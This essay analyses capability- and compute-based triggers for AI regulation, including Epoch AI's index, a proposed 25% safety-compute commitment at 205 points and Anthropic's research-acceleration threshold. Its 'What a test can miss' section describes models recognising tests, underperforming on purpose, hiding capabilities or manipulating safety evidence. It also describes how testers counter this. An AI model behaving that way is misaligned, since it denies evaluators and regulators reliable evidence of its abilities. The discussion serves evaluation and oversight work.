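Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 139.7 in the 2025 data and 142 in the later figures quoted above, although the model was the same. A law that set a threshold score would therefore have to specify a version of the index, much as a loss limit would have to specify the test text.

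A general score can also miss specific dangers. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A tool for designing viruses could be one such model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the index, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and an index of mathematics tests all began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. A fourth measure, which allows five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that accelerated mostly reflect mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A ten-point rise in the general index may therefore mean a large gain in hacking and a small one in laboratory biology.

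### The proposal for a trigger at 205

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI companies commit to using a quarter of their compute for safety by the time models reach 205 on this index. The share would rise as models improved. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of capital costs.

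The reasoning behind 205 compares the worst damage from nuclear power with the worst from AI. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion. For AI, the post uses a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost roughly $3 to 6 billion when the strongest public model scored 169. It then assumes that danger doubles with every five points. On these assumptions, an AI attack could cause as much damage as Chernobyl at a score between

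169 + 5 × log₂(700/6) ≈ 203 and 169 + 5 × log₂(700/3) ≈ 208.

The weakest assumption is that danger doubles every five points. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling in METR's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified. The same calculation would give 190 to 193 if danger doubled every three points, and 238 to 248 if it doubled every ten.

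A trigger at 205, the level of the worst nuclear disaster, also seems late. On ptd's assumption, an attack could cause a tenth of that damage at roughly 188, about 17 points lower. ptd accepts that 205 is not enough, since a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project puts AI that rivals top human experts across nearly all cognitive work at about 210. ptd's aim is to get companies to accept a concrete commitment that later rules can build on.

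Someone would also have to decide whose score counts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, but Anthropic's internal version of the index gives the same model 179.4. On ptd's assumption, that gap amounts to a doubling of danger. On Anthropic's scale, the company's best released models gained about 9.5 points in roughly five months of 2026. At that pace they would reach 205 in a little over a year.

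EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for one week. If the 25% spending target refers to the same total, Anthropic would have to quadruple safety's share of its research compute. It could achieve part of that by relabelling existing work, which is why Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies relabel activities to get around it.

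The nuclear comparison is a reason to spend heavily on safety before an accident, but it gives little support for choosing a score of 205. That score is usable as a trigger for a commitment because anyone can see whether a public model has reached it, though it is a nearly arbitrary estimate of where serious danger begins.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research, which for now applies only to AI research, crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The baseline for that doubling is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Neither test depends on a fixed set of tasks.

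Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute rises 9-fold. At twice the pace, it would rise 81-fold. If training compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, and a ceiling on training compute would have to fall 27-fold a year to keep limiting the same capability. This trigger would therefore give regulators some warning that compute thresholds are about to become outdated much faster.

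The effect on individual researchers would have to be even larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, AI would then have to multiply researchers' work by the square of that speedup, which is four to nine. Because good ideas get harder to find, she thinks the multiplier might currently be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

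The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR concluded that the survey provided little information about the overall risk.

By the summer, Anthropic was very close to its threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking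 that the threshold had not been crossed.

Nobody can measure how much AI speeds up research precisely enough to tell a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. METR's estimate for the year to October 2026 ranged from 1.3 to 3. Better instruments could settle similar disputes over nuclear tests near 150 kilotons, but here the baseline is a guess about how fast progress would have been without AI.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself.

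Using expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledges that it has previously recognized an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing did not name the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expected.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had access to much more. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, citing the risk of helping other developers. An evaluator needs the company's cooperation to measure the pace of its research, unlike American seismologists, who could record Soviet explosions from abroad without Moscow's permission.

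Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Regular figures would make it easier to notice a change in the pace of AI development, even if no one could tell from them exactly when it had doubled.

### Predicting the result in advance

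A model has to exist before anyone can test it. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, its parameters are already on a company's servers, where someone could steal them or an employee could misuse them.

Nuclear weapon designers had a similar problem because they could measure a device's yield only by exploding it. They had to predict the yield and aim below 150 kilotons, and the two governments excused slight mistakes. AI developers can also forecast from smaller runs and leave a margin, and they can predict loss fairly accurately.

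Forecasts of AI capability are less reliable than forecasts of nuclear yield. Claude Fable 5.2's record score was higher than the trend for earlier reasoning models predicted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. A wrong forecast also has longer-lasting effects, because a model that turns out too capable can be copied and used for years, while a nuclear test that reaches 155 kilotons is over in an instant.

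A developer, however, can stop a training run partway through. Suppose a new run will end with four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model. The new model will match the older one's effective compute roughly a quarter of the way through. If testers then examine a snapshot after every further tenth of the run, effective compute never rises by more than 40% between tests, compared with the fourfold step in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

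A snapshot of an unfinished model has not been through reinforcement learning, so it may seem much weaker than the final version. Testers could give some snapshots a short round of the later training before examining them. They would also need to test again during the real reinforcement learning.

### What a test can miss

Test results depend heavily on how testers use the model. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36% of a set of competition mathematics problems in its standard setting and 78% when allowed to write out a long chain of reasoning. Its score on the index rose from 138.1 to 142.5, so a threshold of 140 would have covered the model only with the long reasoning.

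More thinking does not always improve a model's score. GPT-5 scored slightly lower at its high setting than at its medium one, so testers have to try several approaches and count the best result. Users may still find a better approach after release. Anthropic tried to allow for this in its 2025 policy by considering whether a model would stay below the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", which requires someone to judge what would count as surprising.

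A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, or do worse than it could. Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might notice tests more often, than the company believes. Its current policy warns that at higher levels AI systems might carry out much of the safety research themselves, which would give them a chance to manipulate the evidence. Nuclear tests did not have this problem, because a device's yield does not depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

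Testers with access to a model's parameters can train it briefly on the task being tested, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. They can also study its internal workings for signs that it has recognised the test. Neither method is certain to work, so high scores are much better evidence than low ones, provided the model hasn't seen the questions before. A model that designs a working attack in a test has that ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right approach.

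Some developers now train for high benchmark scores, but a trigger based on tested capability would give them a reason to want low ones. A company could train a model to fail a narrow test on biological weapons at almost no commercial cost. Regulators would need to test a version without such training, especially for open-weight models, whose users can often undo it.

### Compute first, capability second

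Most of these problems are easier to manage if compute is the first filter and thorough testing comes second, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Skilled testers can then concentrate on a few models. Their tests can clear models that used a lot of compute but are not dangerous, though they won't catch dangerous models that the filter missed.

Capability tests miss capable models that the compute filter never selects. The European Commission can designate those models under the criteria in Annex XIII, but only one at a time. Effective compute would be a better first filter, though a regulator would need to know a company's methods to calculate it.

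An inexpensive automated test could serve much of the same purpose. All six models in the earlier comparison of open and closed models scored at least 142 on Epoch AI's index, so a first filter at 140 would have selected them all, even though three took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. As open models improve, more of them will exceed a fixed score, and the rule should select them if the capability it targets stays dangerous.

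A workable sequence would start with a low compute threshold that requires the developer to notify the regulator and plan its tests before training. Quick automated tests during training would then determine which models need a full examination, which would have to happen before the company used the model, even internally. The compute threshold would still need lowering from time to time, but a small delay in lowering it would do less harm because the threshold would no longer determine which models count as dangerous. A delay would still matter for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.
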